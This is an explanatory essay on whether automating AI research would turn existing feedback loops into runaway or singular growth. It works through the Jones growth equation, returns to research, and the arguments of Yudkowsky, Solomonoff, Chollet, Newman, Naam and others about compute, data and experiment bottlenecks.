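# Whether taking humans out of the research loop turns stable feedback into runaway growth

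## What a research loop is and when its growth runs away

A research loop is a cycle in which research produces improvements that make later research more productive. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, and physicists' discoveries go into the instruments they use to make further discoveries. At AI companies, models write code and run experiments for the teams building the next models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether he was right depends on what happens in a closed loop, where AI does all the research work, so that better AI directly means more or better research.

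François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that the pace of progress would not change much, because civilisation has always had such loops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes Chollet's central claim: "The recursive loop has been in action for a long time." Chollet held that people's ability to solve problems lies mostly in shared tools and only partly in brains, and that those tools already improve one another. Robots build better robots, and wealth earns more wealth. Yet by his account, physicists did about as well between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, mathematics advances little faster than it did in 1920, and medicine has improved at a roughly steady rate for decades. He explained this by arguing that when one part of a system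 improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky broadly accepted this picture of recent science but blamed human bureaucracies for it, and objected that world output has grown exponentially. He also thought the word "loop" was too loose to settle anything, since the neutrons in a nuclear weapon also form a loop. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but wrote that scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use it to make more progress.

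Some of this disagreement is about which measure to use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. The same progress can therefore be described as linear or exponential. To get further, we need a quantity with a definite scale and an account of what makes it grow.

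### The Jones equation

Most recent work on the question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, and the left-hand side is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. For AI, A usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability needs half as much computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. L is research labour, the thinking that people or AI put into research. θ only sets the units.

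The exponent λ (lambda) stands for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as A rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A on the left and turns the last factor on the right into A^(−β). If β is zero, a fixed team could raise A by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If β is 1, the team's growth rate halves each time A doubles.

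This equation already includes Chollet's loop, because the exponent 1 − β combines the help that existing technology gives researchers with the depletion of easy ideas. When β is between 0 and 1, the help outweighs the depletion, and a fixed team adds more to A each year than it did the year before, though less in percentage terms. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reviews estimates of β that assume λ is 1. Essentially all of them are above zero, including about 0.2 for Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip), about 3 for the US economy, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

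The rest of the argument depends on the return to research, r = λ/β, which is the ratio of the two exponents. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The figures above give an r of about 5 for Moore's law and about one-third for the US economy.

These numbers are less certain than they look. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods for fitting what they call the Jones law of motion and find that the problems start with the data. To study the falling price of light, for instance, economists would have to add up research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and those who tried gave up. Often no available measure of research input explains a technology's progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect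 (λ = 0). The equation works well for deriving what follows from a given r but is much less useful for estimating r.

### Where the research labour comes from

Suppose a technology has λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r is 2, and its first doubling takes 12 months. How long later doublings take depends on the supply of labour.

If labour stays fixed, growth slows, because each doubling of A makes further percentage gains harder by a factor of 2^β, here 1.4, and nothing offsets this. The second doubling takes 17 months, the third 24 and the fourth 34. A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

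If labour grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into steady growth at r times n. Growing labour raises the growth rate of A at λn per year, while rising difficulty lowers it at β times the growth of A. The two effects cancel when A grows at λn/β. In the example, A keeps doubling every 12 months if the research workforce doubles every 24. Jones's rough accounts for the United States since the 1950s have the same form. The labour force grew by about 1 percent a year and the share of it doing research by about 2 percent, so research effort grew by about 3 percent a year. Multiplying that by an r of one-third gives the 1 percent a year that Jones attributes to new ideas.

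In a closed loop, labour depends on A itself. With a fixed stock of computing power C, algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the work is harder. If λ exceeds β, that is, if r exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the example, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, 6 and 4.2. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is exactly 1, they all take the same time.

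The table shows how many months the first four doublings take for this technology and for a harder one with β = 2, where r is 0.5. λ is 1 for both.

| Research labour | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 12, 48, 192, 768 |
| Growing steadily | 12, 12, 12, 12 (labour doubles every 24 months) | 12, 12, 12, 12 (labour doubles every 6 months) |
| Closed loop | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

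The middle row bears directly on Chollet's evidence. When humans do the research, technologies with high and low returns to research can both grow steadily, provided enough people join the work. Moore's law held for decades at about 35 percent a year while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. US productivity also grew steadily, with a return to research perhaps fifteen times lower. If better technology had supplied the researchers in both cases, then according to the equation, growth would have run away in the first and faded in the second. So Chollet's long record of steady progress is not enough to predict how a closed loop would behave.

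Forethought explains the same threshold without exponents, using an example. A system has 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of that output, or 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. When its inputs have doubled to 400, it needs to reinvest 4 units to grow by 1 percent. If output has also doubled, to 40, reinvesting a tenth provides those 4 units and growth stays at 1 percent. If output has instead risen to 80, reinvesting a tenth provides 8 units and growth doubles to 2 percent.

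For most of history, population and technology formed a loop in which growth sped up. More people could farm more land, but they also thought of better ways to farm it, and the extra food supported still more people. By Forethought's figures, the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. It has not doubled again since 2000. Jones notes that women once had four or five children on average and now have about two, which suggests that more output no longer leads to more people.

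The ratio λ/β determines whether a closed loop runs away, and the gap λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but crowding weakens the effect of new labour, so successive doubling times shorten only from 12 months to 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1.

The other refinement covers loops that are only partly closed. Suppose a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds just half a percent to research labour, because people still do much of the work. That half is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Multiplying it by r gives the strength of the loop, and growth runs away only if the strength exceeds 1. An r of 1.5 would be enough for runaway growth in a closed loop, but with an elasticity of one-half the strength is 0.75 and growth fades. Cunningham and colleagues generalise this to longer chains by multiplying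 the elasticities at every step round the loop and allowing for rising difficulty. The elasticity from efficiency to labour could also be greater than 1. The formula L = C × A counts only the number of AI researchers, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this formula as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Feedback, automation, runaway growth and singular growth

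People on both sides often confuse four concepts that Cunningham and colleagues define separately in a table. The equation shows why the four are distinct.

Feedback means only that some of a system's output returns as input. Nearly every technology has it, and AI has had it for a long time. In the table's fixed-labour row, feedback enters through the exponent 1 − β, but growth still slows.

Full automation of research means that AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues define a weaker condition, automatability, under which AI could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, although companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Good argued that because "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may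 not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. In the closed loop with r = 0.5, for example, the machines always succeed in designing better machines, as Good assumed, but progress still slows. After ten doublings they are about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, with a thousand times the research labour, yet the next doubling takes 1,024 years. Good's conclusion also requires r to exceed 1, which is uncertain for AI software, where Forethought puts r at around 1.

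Runaway growth, which economists call self-sustaining acceleration, is growth whose rate keeps rising although no outside input grows. As the last example shows, full automation is not sufficient for it, and in some models it is not necessary either. In one of these, by Jones, machines take over a rising share of research tasks while the economy builds more machines as it grows. Growth runs away once the automated share reaches β, so if β is two-thirds, automating two-thirds of the tasks is enough. That result depends on plentiful machine work making up for scarce human work. Jones distrusts it for a reason close to Chollet's: computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for decades, but US growth has not risen.

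Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In the closed-loop equation, every runaway is singular. With r = 2, the doubling times of 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months keep shrinking in the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. In other equations, growth can run away without reaching infinity at any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. The same paper shows that singular growth also requires the generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once round the loop and return as better research, to shrink towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, while Forethought uses it more loosely.

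According to the paper, probably no one in the field expects to see an actual infinity. Forethought treats accelerating growth as one stretch of an S-shaped curve that flattens as r falls below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also think the elasticities may change along the way, so a loop could run away for a time and then stall. Even a temporary runaway could produce large gains. With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, a closed loop doubles ten times, a thousandfold gain, in a little over three years. A fixed workforce facing the same rise in difficulty would need about 75 years.

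## The proponents' case: human researchers were the fixed input

Proponents of an intelligence explosion argue that progress has been steady because humans did the research. Tools, methods and knowledge have all improved one another, but every loop that Chollet described ran through human brains, which did not improve. Yudkowsky has made this argument since the 1990s. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in 2008. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets it out at greater length.

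The claim is about the individual researcher, since the number of researchers has grown a great deal. A researcher's brain has the same basic design as it had thousands of years ago and works at a set speed, and each researcher takes decades to raise and train. A researcher made of software need not have any of these limits.

### The brain's design has not changed

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that all the technological progress we know of came from "essentially constant human brain architectures". He allowed that people may have evolved a little over the past ten thousand years, but by far less than the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

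One of his 2008 posts traces the steps behind building a bridge. Natural selection produced the brain, people used it to develop science and mathematics, those methods led to an understanding of gravity, and engineers used that understanding to design the bridge. Feedback has long connected the later steps, as when better methods bring more knowledge or better farming feeds more specialists. But no discovery has let people redesign the brain.

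Software could improve its own design. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm. If the AI installs a better one, it becomes better at solving the next problem, which may be another part of its own design. When some people told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself in this way, he replied that inventing agriculture and "directly rewriting your own source code" are too different for us to assume they will go at a similar pace.

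Of the advantages that software makes possible, he expected better-designed minds to matter most, followed by larger and faster minds, and then a greater number of minds. His main evidence was evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet no number of chimpanzees could do an engineer's job. Natural selection produced that difference without foresight and, as far as he could tell, without slowing down. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that if a blind process could keep finding improvements, a designer that gets better as it works should find them faster and faster.

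This is thin evidence for a claim about engineering. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the fossil record is hard to quantify, that someone could pick the named species to suit the argument, and that evolution and AI engineers almost certainly face different difficulties. There is also a selection effect, because anyone looking back to judge how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did.

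### Neurons are slow

Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concluded that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster than the human brain does. At that speed a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would take about 21 hours.

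Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for speed, because much research has to happen in order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky thought science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though he blamed some of this on bureaucracy and said the sociology of science was not really his field.

In the Jones equation, λ reflects how crowding weakens the effect of extra researchers. But if the same researchers all think twice as fast, and nothing else holds them up, they do two years of research in one, whatever λ is. So a closed loop that turns better algorithms into faster thinking runs away if β is below 1, while a loop that turns them into more copies runs away only if β is below λ. For a technology with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, growth would run away with faster thinking but fade with more copies.

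Speed isn't always an option, however. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that chips had barely become faster at carrying out steps in sequence since 2004. Newer chips mostly did more things at once, which helps more with running extra copies of an AI than with making one copy think faster.

### Nobody can duplicate a trained researcher

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2017 reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, that every new human has to learn from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) pointed out that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would be cheap, because it could take over the first one's memory. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science. He expected that within about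 ten years of building one machine as capable as a person, it would be possible to build ten thousand, enough to match all of those scientists and engineers.

Yudkowsky used a chess game to illustrate what people lose because they can't be copied. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months. The team played far better than its best individual members, but they could share ideas only in words and couldn't copy the best player's skill into everyone else. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the example as evidence.

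In an afterthought to his article, Solomonoff suggested that one large machine would do even better than many separate ones. He reasoned that two scientists working independently have about twice the output of one, but the parts of a single machine could share their half-formed thoughts in full detail. A machine n times as large might therefore be much more than n times as productive.

Of AI's advantages, recent economic models rely most on copying, since the closed-loop equation counts only the number of AI researchers. If Yudkowsky's ranking is right, these models leave out the largest gains. But they don't depend on his evidence about evolution, only on having an AI that can do a researcher's job and enough computing power to run many copies of it.

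### The four-year series

The best-known illustration of the argument is a short sum. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles every two years, and that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the job of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

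2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky (1996) argued in a message to a mailing list that computers would become infinitely fast after four years. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called this the "speed explosion" and credited the idea to Solomonoff.

Solomonoff's own version is different. He considered a growing number of machines, and assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. He used two equations:

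dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. The amount of computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The constant a is 0.173, which makes costs halve every four years when c is 1.

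The first equation describes money buying more machine researchers. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly, so the same money buys more researchers. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity in 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. He didn't expect an actual infinity, which in science usually means that the equations no longer hold. But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

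The simpler four-year series depends on five premises:

- The AI is as good as the people who now design computers, at every part of the job.
- It runs on the computers it designs, and all of its thinking speeds up in proportion.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before.
- Only thinking takes time, so building and testing the new computers adds no delay.
- Physics allows many more doublings.

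Hanson had challenged the third premise before Yudkowsky sent his message. He suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that "recursive Moore's Law" could outpace any such difficulty. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why computing power would double every two subjective years, meaning years as the faster researchers experience them.

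The premise that each doubling takes a constant amount of thinking means that β is zero in the Jones equation. Jones reports an estimate of about 0.2 for Moore's law, so the premise is false, but the series then adds up to 4.7 years and the conclusion hardly changes. The total is 6.8 years if β is 0.5 and 30 years if it is 0.9. If β is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and computers never reach infinite speed. The answer to Hanson therefore depends on the measured value of β, and Yudkowsky's 1996 message simply assumed a favourable value.

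Yudkowsky stopped treating the series as a forecast. In 2008 he called his earlier reasoning "horrifyingly naive". In 2013 he worked through the series again with a doubling time of 18 months, for a total of 36 months, but added that readers might not believe the result as a quantitative estimate. By then he thought that a self-improving AI would rewrite its algorithms and move onto existing computers, and would wait for new chips only if it had no other options.

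Yudkowsky kept a weaker claim, which he explained through an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's chart showed Moore's law continuing on the same trend even after a thousand-dollar computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that chips improve because engineers work on them, not because 18 months pass. If the engineers became much faster, progress should rise above the old trend. He compared this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that a trend that holds under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once the US Federal Reserve let inflation rise to bring unemployment down, because employers and workers changed their expectations.

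This is a good argument against assuming that research in a closed loop would continue at its past pace. It doesn't establish how much faster research would go, or whether it would keep accelerating.

### Why Yudkowsky expected a fizzle or a runaway

In 2008 Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that if a system's output becomes what improves the system, "it should either flatline or blow up". Steady progress would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

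He explained the change with a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total receipts grow in a straight line: $10 after one year, $20 after two, $30 after three. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, your total receipts grow exponentially. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his 2008 posts, a friend buys a $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays each year, and insists that this is recursion because past earnings have raised present income. Yudkowsky meant that a loop has to keep reinvesting its gains.

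Many self-improvement loops stall. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, may be able to optimise itself, but it does this once, becomes perhaps 50 percent faster, and has nothing further to improve. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised some of its own rules of thumb, made a few more changes, and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought that early AI systems would stall in the same way unless people kept improving them. He expected that one of them would at some point start making improvements large enough to lead to others, and that its abilities would then increase sharply within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

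He ruled out a steady middle course on historical grounds. Natural selection, working at a constant rate, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Those brains then improved technology exponentially while staying constant themselves. If technology now improves the brains as well, he argued, growth should be faster than exponential, unless returns collapse just as AI takes over. Hanson replied that new kinds of growth had opened up further kinds before, and that the question was how similar those cases were to this one.

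Yudkowsky's keyhole exists in some equations but not in others. Reinvested interest grows at a steady percentage rate whatever the interest rate is. A nuclear chain reaction, which he also used as an illustration, behaves the same way. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A higher figure would have made the doubling time shorter but still constant. In the closed-loop equation, by contrast, growth is steady only if λ and β are exactly equal, which is the kind of keyhole he meant.

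Even there, growth on either side of the threshold can look steady for a long time. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.9, growth runs away, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last, and the tenth, which completes a roughly thousandfold gain, still takes more than six months. If β is 1.1, growth fades, and the tenth doubling takes about 22 months. Forethought's uncertain estimate of r for AI software would put AI in this range.

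People also use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely now. Yudkowsky reserved it for an AI that rewrites its own thinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all the work, and to cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress.

### When thinking is not what holds research up

Faster or more numerous thinkers help only if thinking was the constraint. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in 2013. Particle physicists have to wait for accelerators, and astronomers for telescopes. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he wrote, they would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". But progress in pure mathematics has depended almost entirely on how fast people can think.

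He suggested that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were what limited progress, lab managers would keep it running overnight, as observatories and accelerator teams do. By this test, AI research has something in common with astronomy, since AI companies run their large training jobs day and night.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky put rough numbers on the objection. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster than people and have access to computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. To get results sooner, they would have to run smaller experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. He thought that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5.

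These guesses count against Chollet's view that brains were never a significant bottleneck, but they also weaken the case for runaway growth. A 50-fold gain from a thousandfold increase in speed implies an average elasticity of about 0.57. A loop with that elasticity runs away only if β is below 0.57. Moore's law, at about 0.2, would still meet that condition, but many of the technologies with higher estimates would not.

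Yudkowsky's main reply was that minds also find ways round shortages. Nobody could buy faster brains for researchers, so there was little reason to build much faster instruments. Once instruments became the constraint, money and effort would go into improving them. Researchers could also learn more from data others had already collected. "Smart agents will try to deliberately bypass these bottlenecks and often succeed," he told Chollet. In his view, this is why the world economy keeps growing and didn't run out of wheat in 1200.

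The economy is an awkward example for Yudkowsky because it has overcome its shortages while growing only a few percent a year. Runaway growth would require people or machines to overcome shortages faster and faster. Yudkowsky accepted that building new instruments takes much longer than writing a new algorithm, and that this delay might prevent a sudden explosion.

His favourite way to avoid the delay was protein folding. If an AI could work out protein structures by thought alone, he wrote, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting single-protein structures. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so existing data did hold far more than people had got from it. Molecular nanotechnology did not soon follow, though Yudkowsky had a much more capable AI in mind. Biologists who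 use AlphaFold still have to make their proteins and test them in a laboratory.

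## The skeptics' case: other inputs already set the pace

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion expect AI research to follow the same pattern as biology after AlphaFold, where one step became much faster and the work then waited on the next. Besides ideas, AI research needs computing power, experiments, training data, hardware and money, and some of its steps take a fixed amount of time. If any of these other inputs is scarcer than thinking, automating the thinking only produces more ideas that have to wait for it.

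Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. Even if AI did the thinking instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so research could go at most twice as fast. If the experiments took only one week of the ten, research could go up to ten times as fast.

This assumes that better thinking can't shorten the wait, for example by finding a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much a company has of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity between thinking and computing power at four AI companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) ranks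 a shortage of computing power among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

### Newman: every feedback loop meets a limit

Steve Newman, a software engineer, wrote *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* in the days of GPT-4. He begins with a manufacturing company that keeps reinvesting its profits in research that raises its profits, until it makes everything on Earth and starts colonising other planets. No real company has done this, because a dollar of research can return less than a dollar. In Newman's example, a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets spends $5 million on research that makes its process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. In the terms used earlier, this loop's strength is below 1.

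Other loops grow quickly for a time and then stop. Smartphone sales and quality grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a smartphone had one. Better chips run chip-design software faster, but the manufacturing process limits how good the chips can be. For AI, Newman suggested four possible limits: computing hardware, training data, the rising difficulty of finding improvements, and some kind of complexity that makes it hard to far exceed human intelligence.

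He guessed that full automation might multiply the AI research workforce by about 100. But he cited an estimate that staff accounted for only 18 percent of the cost of training a leading model, and hardware for most of the rest. He expected many of the new researchers' ideas to go untested for lack of computing power. He could imagine progress doubling for several years, or merely keeping up its existing pace for a bit longer. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Economists sometimes use an input's share of costs to estimate its elasticity, and with an elasticity of 0.18, a hundred times as much labour raises output about 2.3 times. This shortcut is least reliable for changes this large.

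Newman claimed only that an explosion is not inevitable. He thought that AI researchers well above human level might set off rapid acceleration within months or years, or that rising difficulty might cancel out their advantage.

Few proponents would deny that every loop meets a limit. Forethought, for example, expects growth to flatten eventually. But the distance to that limit matters, and the loop between population and technology sped up for thousands of years before it stopped. Newman also argued that no recursive process has ever spiralled completely out of control, because Earth still exists in its current form. But if one had, nobody would be here to discuss it, and Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution has the same weakness.

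One of the signs Newman said to watch for was how much of the research AI does, which has changed a great deal since he wrote. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites a report by Anthropic that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Newman considered a large AI contribution necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. The sign he put first was whether AI improves faster than research spending grows. He argued that if companies can keep up the pace only by spending exponentially more, the loop is not self-sustaining.

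### How much growth a limit allows

A fixed input caps the speed of research at some multiple of today's, which we can call M. How much this matters depends on M and on how quickly research gets harder. Take the earlier example of a technology with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. Suppose AI makes research M times as fast straight away and can't make it any faster. Growth then slows as the remaining ideas get harder, and it falls back to its original rate once A has risen by a factor of

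M^(1/β)

which in this case is M squared. If M is 2, that is a fourfold gain, and it takes about 14 months. If M is 10, it is a hundredfold gain in 26 months, which the original workforce would have needed almost 22 years to achieve. And if M is 50, as Yudkowsky guessed for very fast AI researchers, it is a 2,500-fold gain.

A cap rules out endless acceleration, but a high one still allows enormous progress before growth slows. For a harder technology, with β = 2, a cap of 10 allows only a threefold gain.

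The cap can also rise if the loop produces more of the scarce input. AI can write more efficient code, so the same chips can run more experiments, and it can earn money to buy more chips. It may be able to produce its own training data. Elapsed time is harder to deal with, because a company can't buy more of it and can only shorten the steps that take time.

To settle the matter for computing power, we would need to know how much progress slows when researchers have fewer chips, and how much of that loss extra thinking can offset. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says experts disagree wildly about how much a large AI workforce would accelerate progress.

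### Naam: full autonomy without a runaway

Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who predicted the fall in solar and battery costs long before most people noticed it. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Naam assumes for the sake of argument that AI could do all the research on its own. He still expects no runaway growth, because he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself.

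In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) summarises Naam's essay, which he had earlier published on his blog. By Smith's account, Naam argues that each increase in AI's abilities should speed up research by less than the one before, and that accelerating progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also argues that rapidly growing budgets contribute to today's improvement and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. In his view, automation might do little more than offset the rising difficulty of making progress.

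Newman's argument requires growth to reach a limit eventually. Naam's would hold even if no input ever ran out, as long as each round of improvement led to a smaller one.

He still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same. One of his supporting points has since weakened. In September he saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but in November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

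A single doubling doesn't refute Naam, since a weak loop can also raise the pace once. The test is whether successive improvements keep arriving faster when spending on chips and experiments stays flat. Companies are still increasing that spending, so its effect is hard to separate from the loop's.

### The shortage of data

Matthew Barnett puts more weight on specific shortages. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, which builds simulated tasks for training AI, so he has first-hand knowledge of the data problem but also a commercial interest in it.

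Ege Erdil and Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of a researcher's work isn't reasoning. Researchers also have to act independently, handle images as well as text, and keep a long project coherent. Erdil and Barnett concluded that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. If they are right, closing the research loop requires training data for a very wide range of skills.

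Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, defines the disputed explosion as one in which computing power is fixed and the amount of data, apart from what AI generates, is roughly fixed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives it more than 50 percent.

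Language models first learn from huge collections of text, and AI companies have already used much of the best of it. The companies increasingly train models through practice too. A model attempts a task in a training environment that simulates a workplace, a program scores the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

Building these environments takes skilled labour. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a foreign company mostly with borrowed money. To teach a model this work, a data company hires someone who does it for a living to prepare realistic documents and spreadsheets and write the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments from an industry that invertedpassion values at $10 billion.

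In July 2026, the news site Transformer interviewed people on both sides of the question. Its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' annual spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars within two years. They still spend far more on computing power, which suggests they could afford to spend much more on data. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects that "the market economy will find a way."

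Peter McIntyre's experience suggests that there are limits to what money can buy. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for several leading AI companies, including some that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. He needs expert attackers for this work, and he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He also warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

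Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the necessary data exists yet at any price. Much of what researchers know is in their heads, and some of the data depends on studies nobody has run. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to use them would probably fail. Delays like this could lengthen an explosion by several years.

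Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees with part of this and finds it plausible that data will significantly delay the automation of AI research. This is because there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The two sides disagree more about what happens after AI has learned to do AI research.

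### Tasks without a checkable answer

Training environments work best when a program can check the answer. A program can run code against tests or verify a mathematical proof, but a decision to abandon a line of research is much harder to score.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and asked AI agents to investigate them without seeing the papers. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents could do the engineering, but they chose hypotheses poorly, made little use of feedback and persisted with approaches that were plainly failing.

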